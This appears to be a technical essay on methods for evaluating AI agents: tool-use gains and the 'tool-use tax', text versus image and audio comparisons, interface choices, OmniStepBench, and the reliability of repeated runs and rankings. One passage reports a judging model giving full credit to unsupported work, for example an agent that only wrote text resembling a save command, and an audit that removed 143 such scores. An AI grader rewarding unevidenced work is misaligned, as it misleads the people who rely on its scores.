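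It is harder to tell how much of this gain comes from the tools themselves. The run with tools could use up to 3 million tokens per question, and the harness condensed the history every 50,000 tokens. If the run without tools had a lower token limit, the extra tokens may explain part of the gain. Anthropic also took precautions against leaked answers, which could make the gain look smaller. It blocked known sources of the questions, had Claude Opus 4.6 check the logs, and marked an answer wrong if the model had retrieved it from such a source. The model might have answered some of those questions correctly without the leak, so this rule can only lower the score with tools.

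### The cost of the calling format

Tools can lower a score even when they work correctly, because the model has to follow a special format, choose a tool, write the call and interpret the output. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call this loss the "tool-use tax". They measured it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. They made most of the questions harder by adding related but irrelevant material.

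The researchers moved from plain reasoning to full tool use in three steps. They first rewrote the prompt in the style of tool calling without offering any tools. Then they let the model make calls but returned a useless dummy result. Finally, they connected the real tools. The changes in accuracy add up exactly to the total effect:

total effect = change from format + change from dummy calls + change from real results

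On the arithmetic problems, where the only tool was a calculator, the results were as follows.

| Model | Plain reasoning | Tool-style prompt | Dummy tool | Real tool | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.4% | 84.8% | 30.6% | 52.1% | −33.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.4% | 78.6% | 50.9% | 75.8% | −15.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% | 86.8% | 48.8% | 76.6% | −14.1 |

All three models did much worse with a calculator than without one. The irrelevant material does not explain this, because the gap was even larger for GPT-4.1-mini on the original problems, where it scored 93.2% without the calculator and 75.4% with it. On HotpotQA, where the tools could search the passages, the three models lost only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

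The total effect is more reliable than its division into parts. A dummy result in place of a number can confuse the model, so the drop at that step includes the harm from a broken tool as well as the effect of the format. If the dummy result had been an instruction to work out the answer without the tool, the drop would probably have been smaller. The gain from connecting the real tool would then have been smaller by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged.

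In another test, Zhang and colleagues had the calculator return the correct final answer whatever the model typed. GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 82.2%, compared with 90.7% without tools, so calculation was not the only difficulty. For Qwen3-4B, the most common failure in normal tool use was stopping before it had done enough successful calculations. Prompting the agent to reflect on each calculation, and using a small program that sometimes made it take another step, closed three-quarters of that model's gap but only 5% of GPT-4.1-mini's.

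The calculator also added little to what the models could already do. Of 2,500 problems, GPT-4.1-mini solved 780 with the real calculator that it missed with the dummy, but it had solved 744 of those by plain reasoning, leaving 36 that it solved only with the calculator. On HotpotQA, it solved 57 problems with the real tools that it missed with the dummy, and it had missed 25 of those with plain reasoning. Comparing a real tool with a dummy therefore badly overstates what the tool adds.

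These are small or old models doing arithmetic that they can do unaided, so the size of the tax is weak evidence about current agents. Claude Mythos Preview gained from tools on Humanity's Last Exam, so any tax there was smaller than the benefit, but its size can't be worked out from the net gain. Part of the remedy is to call tools only when they are worth calling. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) judge each call by whether the model needs it, whether it will help and whether it fits the budget. They found that models misjudge their own need for tools, and that small predictors trained on a model's internal activity generally estimated that need better than the model's own reports.

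Scores with and without tools vary widely on both text and images.

| Input | Test | Model | Tools | Without | With | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GSM8K, mostly with added material | GPT-4.1-mini | Calculator | 90.7% | 76.6% | −14.1 |
| Text | MedMCQA | Tongyi Deep Research | Web search | 72.5% | 87.3% | +14.8 |
| Text, some images | Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | Web search, page reader, code | 56.8% | 64.7% | +7.9 |
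| Images | MME-RealWorld-Lite | Qwen3-VL-8B | Crop and enlarge | 54.7% | 51.0% | −3.7 |
| Images | VisualProbe | Mini-o3 | Crop and enlarge | 33.7% | 55.0% | +21.3 |
| Images | AgentVista | Gemini 3 Pro | Search, page reader, code | 18.2% | 27.3% | +9.1 |

How much a tool adds depends more on what the model lacks than on the form of the input. Web search supplied medical facts that Tongyi lacked, along with some leaked answers, while the calculator did sums that GPT-4.1-mini could already do. The models, budgets and prompts all differ between rows, so the rows can't be used to rank the tools.

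### Choosing a fair baseline without tools

The measured gain is the difference between a run with tools and a run without them, so a poorly designed baseline can show a gain that the tools didn't produce. When Guo and colleagues forbade Thyme to write code, its score on MathVerse, a set of problems with diagrams, fell from 47.3% to 41.6%. That is a loss of about 220 problems, but Thyme had used a tool on only 48 when tools were available. Using tools corrected its answers to 11 of those and spoiled none. The remaining losses, roughly 200, must have come from problems on which Thyme never used a tool. Scores varied too little between reruns to explain this, so the prompt forbidding code probably made the agent worse at mathematics.

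The way a study withholds tools can even change whether they appear to help or hurt. Guo and colleagues found that Thyme scored 82.7% on V* with tools and 83.8% without. Wang and colleagues, who used a different prompt, found 83.2% with tools and 80.2% without. V* has only 191 questions, so the two scores without tools are seven questions apart, and chance may account for much of the difference.

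Comparing an agent with a separately trained model that uses no tools avoids testing the agent in a way it wasn't trained to work, and can expose a weak baseline. On TreeBench, a test of detailed visual reasoning, DeepEyesV2 scored 41.5% with tools and 33.1% without, an apparent gain of 8.4 points. The pure-text reasoner scored 42.2% without tools. However, Guo and colleagues trained that model on a filtered set of problems, with explanations rewritten by another model. The comparison therefore shows that a model of this size can do the task without tools, but it doesn't show that DeepEyesV2 could have done so.

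For a general model that works well without tools, the fairest baseline is usually the same model with a prompt that does not mention tools, rather than one that forbids them. The evaluator should try several such prompts on separate problems and keep the best, since the run with tools normally gets similar care. Both runs should have the same token budget and, for visual tasks, the same image resolution. If the harness shrinks a photo before the model sees it, a cropping tool may help by restoring the lost detail, and sending the full photo might work just as well. A dummy tool can help explain why tools lower a score, but it should not replace the run without tools.

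The design also needs a second run with tools, to show how many answers change by chance. Suppose an agent attempts 500 problems with and without tools, and adding tools changes 75 answers from wrong to right and 35 from right to wrong. The net gain is 40 problems, or 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 12. If 35 answers also change from right to wrong between the two runs with tools, the losses may just be chance variation. If only five do, the tools are probably causing some of the losses, and the evaluator can look for the reason in the logs of those trials.

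## Separating the effect of modality from the difficulty of the task

Agents often score lower on tests with images than on tests with text. This is weak evidence that they see poorly, because the two tests usually differ in much more than the form of the input. They take their tasks from different sources, give the agent different tools and apply different grading standards, and people may find one of them harder too. The gap between the scores is roughly a sum:

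observed gap = effect of modality + effect of harder tasks + effect of tools + effect of grading

Subtracting one score from the other gives only the total.

An evaluator could try to correct for difficulty by comparing agents with people on each test, but this works only if people and models find the same things hard. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgement from images. People correctly answered 87.2% of its questions about relations, such as which object is closer to another, but only 71.3% of its questions about distance thresholds, such as how many objects are near another. GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% and 85.6%. Its lead over people doubled from 7.0 to 14.3 points, even though it made more mistakes on the second kind of question. (People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so these figures are approximate.)

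A much stronger control is to keep the content the same and change only its form.

### The same question as text and as an image

*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) introduces REST, a test that gives a model each question in three forms: as text, as an image of that text in black on white, and with part of the question in text and the rest in an image. The questions come from MMLU, ARC (school science), GSM-Symbolic (school arithmetic) and SoEBench, a new set of simultaneous equations that the models cannot have seen in training. To keep the images easy to read, the researchers left out questions that were longer than 800 characters or contained mathematical typesetting code.

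Each model also has to transcribe the picture, and a question counts in the main analysis only if the model transcribes every letter and digit correctly. A wrong answer is therefore unlikely to be a simple reading error. The check can still miss some reading errors, because a model may read less carefully when solving a problem than when transcribing one.

The main measure is the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer in all three forms. Results for five of the 15 models follow. The last column covers all four sets of questions.

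| Model | MMLU, text | MMLU, image | Arithmetic, text | Arithmetic, image | Same answer in all forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3% | 87.8% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 90.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.1% | 85.1% | 95.6% | 94.1% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.3% | 83.5% | 93.6% | 93.0% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4% | 77.0% | 91.4% | 89.0% | 71.3% |
| Phi-4 | 47.0% | 31.4% | 76.5% | 54.5% | 14.9% |

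GPT-5-mini scored only 1 to 1.5 points lower when questions were shown as images instead of text, but its answer changed between the two versions on more than 9% of them. As with tool use, the gains and losses largely cancel out in the average. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with images. Testing a model on a reworded text version of each question would show how often its answers change even when the modality stays the same.

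The measure penalizes weak models because their wrong answers tend to vary, and it gives credit for repeating the same mistake. The researchers therefore also looked at the questions that a model solved in at least one form and calculated the share it failed in another. That share was 8.7% for GPT-5-mini and 82.3% for Phi-4. On the arithmetic problems, Phi-4 solved 85.9% in at least one form but only 36.7% in all three.

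Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that models are inherently better with text, and that memorized test questions are not the main reason. Their evidence for the second claim is weaker than they suggest, and memorization may well explain part of the text advantage on the older tests. Of the 15 models, 12 did better with text than with images on MMLU, which has been public for years, but only nine did on the new equations. The equation scores move in steps of two-thirds of a percentage point, which implies about 150 questions, so GPT-5-mini's advantage with text on them (98.7% against 97.3%) is two questions.

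REST+ tests the effect of an image's appearance by rendering each of 1,085 MMLU questions as ten images, nine that combine three fonts with three resolutions and one with coloured letters. The most consistent model, InternVL3-14B, gave the same answer to every version of a question 72.1% of the time, and GPT-5-mini fell to 67.6%. Part of that drop comes from the larger number of versions, which gives a model more chances to change its answer.

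Resolution affected accuracy far more than font did. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3% of the images correctly at 200 dots per inch and 57.4% at 50 dots per inch, where the researchers could still read the text. Changing the font changed most models' accuracy by less than two percentage points. Many models did slightly better with red or yellow letters than with black ones.

The transcription check made little difference in REST, where nearly all the images were easy to read, but it made a large difference in REST+. Haiku's consistency was 65.7% on the questions it had transcribed correctly and 45.8% on all questions. Without the check, an evaluator would have mistaken many errors in reading blurred text for inconsistent reasoning. The same could happen when evaluating an agent if its harness shrinks screenshots before the model receives them.

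### Replacing words with pictures of things

A picture of text tests reading, which is only a small part of vision. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces individual words in MMLU questions with pictures of what they mean, such as playing cards or a petrol tank. The benchmark has 1,516 questions with 6,946 pictures, or about 4.6 per question.

Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the words and checked the replacements. It had to answer the original question correctly, fail when the chosen words were missing, and answer correctly again when a caption replaced each picture. The first two conditions show that the answer depends on those words. The caption condition, like transcription in REST, shows that a model can recover the meaning from the picture.

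All 42 models tested did worse with pictures. The loss ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B and averaged 19.6. Reasoning models lost 10.1 points on average and the others 25.5. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step raised their scores in both forms but did not reliably narrow the gap, so the advantage of reasoning models probably comes from their training. Reasoning models may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to reasoning, such as the quality of the part that processes images.

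Two controls help explain the loss. When Hua and colleagues kept the original text and added blank white images of the same size, accuracy stayed within a point of the text-only score, so the longer input was not the cause. When they replaced each word with a picture of the written word, the loss was much smaller than with pictures of things. This fits the better models' small losses in REST. The models have much more trouble recognising what a picture shows than taking in information through an image.

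The pictures carry slightly less information than the words. Two people each tried to identify 213 of the pictured concepts and got 92.0% and 89.2% right, where guessing would give 25%. Questions contain 4.6 pictures on average, so a person who identifies each picture 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get every picture in a typical question right only about 62% of the time. The rest of the question often makes the meaning clear, but ambiguous pictures probably cause part of the loss. They can't explain most of a 20-point gap, though, because Gemini 3 Flash lost only 4.2 points on the same questions.

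Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage because Gemini also generated the pictures. When Hua and colleagues repeated two of the checks with GPT-5-mini in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the ranking of nine models did not change, but they kept the Gemini-generated pictures. They also tested models on 376 of the questions using photos from an existing collection, and every model lost more accuracy than with the generated pictures. The size of such a loss therefore depends on the pictures as well as the model.

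### Speech and other sounds

The same approach works for audio. *Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses simple logic puzzles in which the rules are always text, but a fact such as "Bob is curious" can be given as a sentence, a synthetic voice recording or a small diagram. Four small open models answered 94.5% of the puzzles correctly when all the facts were text, 74.7% when they were speech and 65.3% when they were diagrams.

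The models could usually recognise a single fact in any form. They did much better when the researchers split the work into two steps, first stating the facts and then reasoning from them. Much of the loss therefore came from having to recognise and reason at once. Splitting the work may not help every model or task. In a similar test by van Sprang and colleagues, having Qwen2.5-VL-32B transcribe the picture before solving the problem raised its score on the equations by 10.1 points but lowered its MMLU score by 3.5.

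XModBench extends the comparison to matched audio and images. In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) gave three models each item from two families of XModBench tasks, once as audio and once as an image. The question, the answer options and their order stayed the same, and only the wording that introduced the recording or image differed. This removes several of the usual differences between audio and visual tests.

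Cho and Park used the items to study how disagreements arise inside a model. They first found the part of the model's internal activity from which they could read its answer. They then took items on which the audio and image answers agreed, and shifted that activity for only the audio or only the image form. This made the answers diverge, while applying the same shift to both forms mostly kept them in agreement. The experiment shows one way a disagreement can arise after the model has processed the input.

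An evaluator needs to report agreement as well as accuracy, because accuracy doesn't show how often the answers differ between forms. A model that scores 70% with audio and 70% with images might solve the same items in both forms, or as few as 40% of all items in both. Agreement alone doesn't show which form the model handles better. Recordings also need the kind of human check that Hua and colleagues ran on their pictures, because a sound and an image of the same event rarely contain exactly the same information.

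### The same task through different interfaces

For agents that operate a computer, an evaluator can keep the task the same and change how the agent sees the screen. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested five models on 181 office tasks under three conditions: screenshots alone, screenshots with an accessibility tree, and screenshots with numbered boxes drawn over clickable items. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam et al., 2026) compared the first two conditions on 275 data-science tasks.

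| Test | Model | Screenshot | Screenshot and tree | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WindowsWorld | Gemini 3 Flash | 17.13% | 20.44% | +3.31 |
| WindowsWorld | Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.55% | 4.97% | +4.42 |
| WindowsWorld | GPT-5.2 | 1.78% | 1.12% | −0.66 |
| DSAgentBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.55% | 56.70% | +6.15 |
| DSAgentBench | GPT-5 | 23.63% | 29.81% | +6.18 |
| DSAgentBench | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 8.13% | 6.61% | −1.52 |

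Individually, most of these changes could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, completed 31 tasks with screenshots alone and 37 when it also had the tree. The pattern in DSAgentBench is more convincing, because adding the tree raised the scores of eight of the nine models, by up to 6.3 points.

Gemini 3 Pro appears to have gained the most in WindowsWorld, rising from 8.29% to 14.77% with the tree, but the two scores seem to cover different numbers of tasks. With the tree, it scored 41.94% on the easiest level, which has 39 tasks. No whole number of successes out of 39 gives that percentage, but 13 successes out of 31 does. The other levels show similar signs of missing trials. If the missing trials count as failures, its overall score with the tree falls to about 12%.

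Numbered boxes did not consistently help. They lowered Gemini 3 Flash's total from 31 tasks to 25 and raised Gemini 3 Pro's from 15 to 18, but more than doubled the time Gemini 3 Pro took per step.

These experiments measure how much an agent benefits from having an accessibility tree in addition to a screenshot. Comparing text with images would require a third condition with the tree alone, as in the older OSWorld comparison. Li and colleagues left that condition out because trees are often incomplete, particularly in professional software with crowded screens. An agent that has only the tree may fail because the tree is missing the button it needs.

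*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 tasks across Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Its published results use only screenshots because every platform can provide them, whereas the quality of the accessibility tree varies with the platform and the program, and some programs have none. If agents had the tree only where it was available, a low score on iOS might reflect a poor tree rather than a harder task. With screenshots alone, the best agent on iOS scored 41.7%, 33.5 points below people, while three leading models beat people on Linux.

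Testing every agent through the same interface makes the comparison more uniform but less informative about what each agent can do. A screenshot-only test underestimates an agent that works best with the tree, and it gives little indication of how an agent would perform for a business that lets it call programs directly. A tree-only test excludes agents that cannot read the tree, such as the open-source agents in DSAgentBench, which could take only screenshots.

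How much a screenshot-only rule lowers scores also depends on the model. GPT-4o's old OSWorld score was lower because it aimed the mouse badly. In *TuringSpace* (2026), a set of interactive spatial puzzles, recent models placed every click and drag at the intended location. Only 7.4% of their failures came from interacting with the screen, and in those cases the model acted too early or missed an important moment.

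As with harnesses, an evaluator can test all agents through a common interface, then repeat a sample of the tasks using the interface that suits each agent best.

### What OmniStepBench compares

*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems ideal for comparing modalities. Its 233 tasks, taken from 22 existing benchmarks, are divided by modality (text or multimodal) and by form of execution (single-step, multi-step, or multi-step with tools). The researchers, most of them at the Chinese technology company Xiaomi, ran 42 models in the same harness, OpenClaw, with the same tools. Eight of the models accept only text and were run on just the text tasks.

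The harness and tools are therefore the same in every cell, but the tasks and graders are not.

| Cell | Tasks | Sources | Grading | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, single-step | 20 | LogiQA, GPQA | Half automatic, half mixed | 96.0 |
| Multimodal, single-step | 20 | SimpleVQA, Humanity's Last Exam | All by a judging model | 70.0 |
| Text, multi-step | 87 | Seven sets, including law, finance and long documents | 64 automatic, 23 by a judging model | 82.8 |
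| Multimodal, multi-step | 26 | CharXiv, MedXpertQA | 16 automatic, 10 by a judging model | 94.2 |
| Text, with tools | 55 | Six sets, including OSWorld and Terminal-Bench 2 | 35 automatic, 20 by a judging model | 70.6 |
| Multimodal, with tools | 25 | AgentVista, MMSearch, MMSearch-Plus | All mixed | 67.6 |

Astra scored 26.0 points lower with images on single-step tasks but 11.4 points higher on multi-step tasks, so a general weakness in vision can't explain both results.

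Differences in where the tasks come from can affect the scores as well as modality. In the single-step comparison, the text tasks include logic puzzles and science questions, while half of the visual tasks are expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. One of these questions shows a diagram of a chemical reaction and asks for the formula of the product. MiMo-V2.5, one of the models that failed it, identified the structure in the diagram and then gave the wrong formula. This counts as a failure on a multimodal task, but the mistake may have been in the chemistry. In the multi-step comparison, 16 of the 26 multimodal tasks are medical questions, some of which a model may be able to answer from memory.

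The division into text and multimodal tasks is debatable. Liu and colleagues give every task in a benchmark the same label and classify OSWorld as text, although other researchers use it to test how well agents read screenshots.

The cells are also small. If a cell has n tasks and an average score of p, the standard error from having sampled only those tasks is at most

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Astra's single-step scores, this gives standard errors of √(0.96 × 0.04/20) = 4.4 points for text and √(0.70 × 0.30/20) = 10.2 points for multimodal tasks. The standard error of the gap is √(4.4² + 10.2²) = 11.1 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 48 points. For the multi-step gap, the standard error is 6.1 points and the interval runs from about −1 to +23, so even the direction is uncertain. With so few tasks and scores near 100%, these intervals are approximate. They also account only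 for chance in which tasks were drawn from these sources, and a different choice of sources could change the gap much more.

Grading also differs between the multimodal and text tasks. A judging model helped grade 55 of the 71 multimodal tasks (77%) but only 53 of the 162 text tasks (33%). If the judge is too generous, it will raise multimodal scores more than text scores.

Liu and colleagues found that the judging model sometimes gave credit without evidence that the agent had done the work. In one trial, a model wrote text that looked like a command to save its answer, but no file appeared, and the judge still gave full marks. Because of such cases, the researchers audited the scores. They used simple rules to flag 182 positive scores with little evidence of work behind them, then had a second judging model, Claude Opus 4.6, review the record of each trial. It judged 143 of these scores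 unsupported, and the researchers set them to zero. In 86 of the 143 cases, the agent had repeated the same steps until it ran out of context.

Nearly all the removed scores (124) came from the 12 models that the researchers ran on their own hardware with a short context limit, and they made up about 10% of those models' 1,241 trials involving a judge. For the 30 commercial models, the audit removed scores from only 19 of 2,855 trials (0.7%), so it can hardly have affected the comparison for Astra. On 100 trials that human experts also scored, the audit cut the judge's average error from 0.098 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, it could correct only undeserved credit, because it did not look for good work that the judge had failed.

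OmniStepBench is better suited to comparing two models within one cell, where the tasks, tools and grading are all the same. The small number of tasks in each cell limits even these comparisons. GPT-5.5 scored 90.0 on the multimodal single-step tasks, 20 points above the newer Astra, but that is a difference of only four tasks.

### Sorting failures by cause

Another approach is to read the failed trials and count how many went wrong because the model misread the image. Kelly and colleagues did this in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), a Google test of 544 questions that are easy for people. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from the 18 models tested, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

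This is good evidence about where the remaining mistakes are, but it doesn't measure how much images lower a score. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. If the 73% also applies to them, perception errors lowered their scores by only about 1.5 to 3 points. The share also depends on how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They used ones that some model had already answered wrongly, so the mix of errors reflects those models' weaknesses.

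Perception errors made up a smaller share of failures in other recent tests. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgements about images, they accounted for 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models. In *TuringSpace* they accounted for 57.1%, with misjudged depth the most common cause for every model. The three figures are not directly comparable, because each depends on how the researchers distinguished perception errors from reasoning errors.

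Error counts are more useful when two models attempt the same tasks. Gemini 4 Argon failed 153 of its 375 attempts in *TuringSpace*, while GPT-6 Astra failed 97. Perception errors made up 39 of Gemini's 56 additional failures, which suggests that Astra's advantage on these puzzles is mostly visual. An evaluator could test this by giving both models a written description of each scene and checking whether the difference disappears.

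Liu and colleagues sorted 333 failed trials on text and multimodal tasks and found that many had causes unrelated to vision. In 90 trials, the agent ran out of time or never wrote the required file, so a better view of an image would not have helped. In another 37, the task depended on an image, but the agent barely looked at it and relied on a web search or a guess.

### A matched design with and without tools

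An evaluator can isolate the effect of modality on an agent's performance by combining matched content with the paired tool test. The same model attempts every problem four times, as text and as an image, each with and without tools. The following scores are invented.

| | Without tools | With tools | Tool gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 80% | 84% | 4 points |
| Image | 65% | 79% | 14 points |
| Text advantage | 15 points | 5 points | |

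Because the problems are the same, the 15-point gap in the first column is the effect of modality without tools. The 5-point gap is what remains with them. The difference between the two tool gains is

(79 − 65) − (84 − 80) = 10 points

so tools help 10 points more with images than with text, and they remove two-thirds of the gap. If both gains were 4 points, tools would make the agent better in general but would not help it with images in particular. A comparison that had only the top-left and bottom-right scores, text without tools and images with tools, would show a 1-point gap and miss all of this.

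The design needs many more problems than an OmniStepBench cell contains. For each problem, the evaluator subtracts the text tool gain from the image tool gain, then averages the differences. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.7, where 1 means one extra success. With 25 problems, the standard error of the average is 0.7/√25 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points, which is too large to detect the 10-point effect reliably. With 400 problems, it is 3.5 points, small enough to detect the effect about 80% of the time.

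All four versions need the same token budget and the same grader, who should be blind to the version. Both tool conditions should offer the same tools, even if some, such as an image cropper, are useless with text. The problems also need to be moderately difficult in text form. If the agent scores 98% without tools, tools can add at most 2 percentage points, and a larger gain with images may only reflect the greater room for improvement.

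The evaluator should also record how the agent uses its tools. An agent with a code interpreter may extract the text from a scan without ever viewing the image, as agents often do in MKA. The gap between modalities then narrows because the tool has converted the input, not because the agent sees better. That result is good for a buyer who needs the work done, but it would mislead someone studying vision.

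Some content has no equivalent in another modality. A written description of AgentVista's cluttered photo of beer cans would have to list the brands, which would do the hard visual part for the agent. The comparison is still useful, because the score with the description shows how well the agent would do if it read the photo perfectly. If an agent scores 30% with the photo and 45% with the description, better vision could add about 15 points, and the remaining failures must have other causes.

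## Repeating runs and judging how reliable a ranking is

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next even when the evaluator has changed nothing. Part of this variation is deliberate, because a language model usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours the most likely token. At temperature zero it should always pick that token, but small rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on what else the server is processing, can still change the choice. Tools also add variation, for example when a website responds slowly.

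Small differences between runs grow because everything the model writes becomes part of the input for its next step. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One task was to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

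Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to get repeatable results. Scores varied between runs at least as much as at the usual temperatures, and DeepSWE-preview's average score in one harness fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

### Average, any-of-k and all-of-k success

Evaluators who repeat runs report up to three figures. Average success is the chance that a single try works. Any-of-k success, which papers usually write as pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k tries works. All-of-k success, or pass^k, is the chance that every one of them works. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try, then

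any-of-k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

all-of-k = p^k

An agent with a 90% chance of success per try succeeds on all eight tries only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). All-of-k suits a bank that will give the agent the same job every day, while any-of-k is enough for a user who can recognise a success and discard the failures.

The evaluator estimates these figures from N runs with c successes by counting groups of k runs. The all-of-k estimate is C(c, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs out of a, and the any-of-k estimate is 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k). Suppose an agent passes a task in six of eight runs. Of the 28 possible pairs of runs, 15 contain two successes and 27 contain at least one, so the estimates for k = 2 are 54% and 96%. Squaring the pass rate to get the all-of-k estimate gives 56% instead. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating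 Agent Reliability* that this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average.

A much larger error comes from applying the formula to a whole benchmark's average instead of to each task. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing work, reports eight runs per model. The last column shows what all-of-8 would be if every task were equally hard for the model.

| Model | Average | All of 8 | Average to the power 8 |
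|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% | Almost 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | Almost 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | Almost 0% |

The real figures are mostly much higher because the tasks differ in difficulty. Opus passed 44% of the tasks every time and failed 13% every time, so luck affected only the other 43%. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had the same average, but GLM-5.2 reliably passed a small set of tasks, while Kimi K3 passed none reliably.

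The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. *Bank-World* (2026) gives three models eight tries at each of 25 banking tasks. In one of its settings, Grok passed 20 tasks at least once and Opus passed 17, but Opus passed six tasks all eight times and Grok did so on only one. With so few tasks, neither difference is conclusive. *Bank-World* also notes that all-of-k predicts future performance only if the tries are independent and the set-up stays the same. An outage at a tool's provider, for instance, could make several tries fail together.

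Milletarì and Kundu used all three figures to compare Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on ThinkingBox, the Microsoft test of business tasks, with repeated runs of every task. The average rose in all five business areas, by 3.9 to 14.5 points, but the any-of-5 scores were too close to separate and the any-of-20 scores were almost identical. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve some of the time. An evaluator who saw only the average could have mistaken the improvement for a new ability.

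When trials earn partial credit, a model's worst score is also informative. In the repaired version of the trade-records test, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked fifth of eight models by average score but scored zero in its worst run. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, never scored below 0.787. *Humanity's First Exam* similarly requires correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

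### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses school exams to explain paired comparison. If two students score 50% and 60% on different exams, the one with 60% may have had easier questions. If they sat the same exam, the gap is better evidence that the higher scorer knows more.

Pairing helps because agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests ten models on 280 chains of coding requests. On the first attempt, all ten models completed 46 chains and none completed another 44. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain would have fallen into each group. These 90 chains don't help rank the models, and a paired comparison ignores them because it uses only tasks on which two agents differ.

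Suppose agent A passes 64% of 500 tasks and agent B passes 60%. If the evaluator treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is √(0.64 × 0.36/500 + 0.60 × 0.40/500) = 3.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from −2 to +10. Now suppose the agents' results differ on only 60 tasks, of which A passes 40 and B passes 20. The formula used in the paired tool test gives a standard error of √60/500 = 1.5 points and an interval from +1 to +7, so A is probably better.

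Averaging over several runs narrows the interval further. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the smallest gap an unpaired comparison can detect with one run per problem is about 11 points. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

A paired result can still apply only to the tasks tested. For the retail tasks in ThinkingBox, Milletarì and Kundu report average success of 64.0% before training and 67.9% after it, each with a standard error of about 4 points. They give the 3.9-point gap a standard error of only 0.8 points. Run-to-run variation alone would produce a standard error of that size, so it shows that the gain would reappear if they reran the same tasks, but not that it would carry over to new ones. Better evidence that it would carry over is that the model improved on 45 retail tasks and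 got worse on 16, a split that would be very unlikely if training had no overall tendency to help.

Advice on how many runs to do has the same limit. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. That many runs is enough to show which agent does better on these 500 tasks, but not whether the same agent would do better on another 500.

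### How reliably benchmarks rank models

The largest study so far, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), examines whether a ranking would hold with new tasks and new harnesses. It analysed 30,859 trials from 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from Harbor-Index. It used generalizability theory, a method psychologists developed to judge how far a test score depends on the particular questions and examiners.

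As in the variance decomposition for harnesses, the researchers add up separate effects of the model, the task, the harness and each pairing of them, this time to predict the log-odds of success on a trial. Model-ranking reliability, a number from 0 to 1, is then

R = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MH/h + V_E/(t × h))

where t is the number of tasks and h the number of harnesses. V_M is the variance between models, which is the signal. V_MT measures how much particular models suit particular tasks, V_MH how much they suit particular harnesses, and V_E everything left over, including luck. The general difficulty of a task and the general quality of a harness do not appear, because they raise or lower every model equally and leave the order unchanged.

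The following variances are illustrative: V_M = 1, V_MT = 1, V_MH = 0.5 and V_E = 3.29. With 50 tasks in two harnesses,

R = 1 / (1 + 1/50 + 0.5/2 + 3.29/100) = 0.77

Running 25 tasks in four harnesses still takes 100 trials per model, but R rises to 0.83. With unlimited tasks in two harnesses, the two terms that contain t disappear and R = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80, so doubling the number of harnesses raises R more than adding any number of tasks. Repeating the original 100 trials without limit would remove V_E but raise R only to 0.79.

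The next table gives the estimates for the leaderboard's nine benchmarks. An agent includes its harness, so differences between harnesses count as signal, not noise, in the "fixed agents" column.

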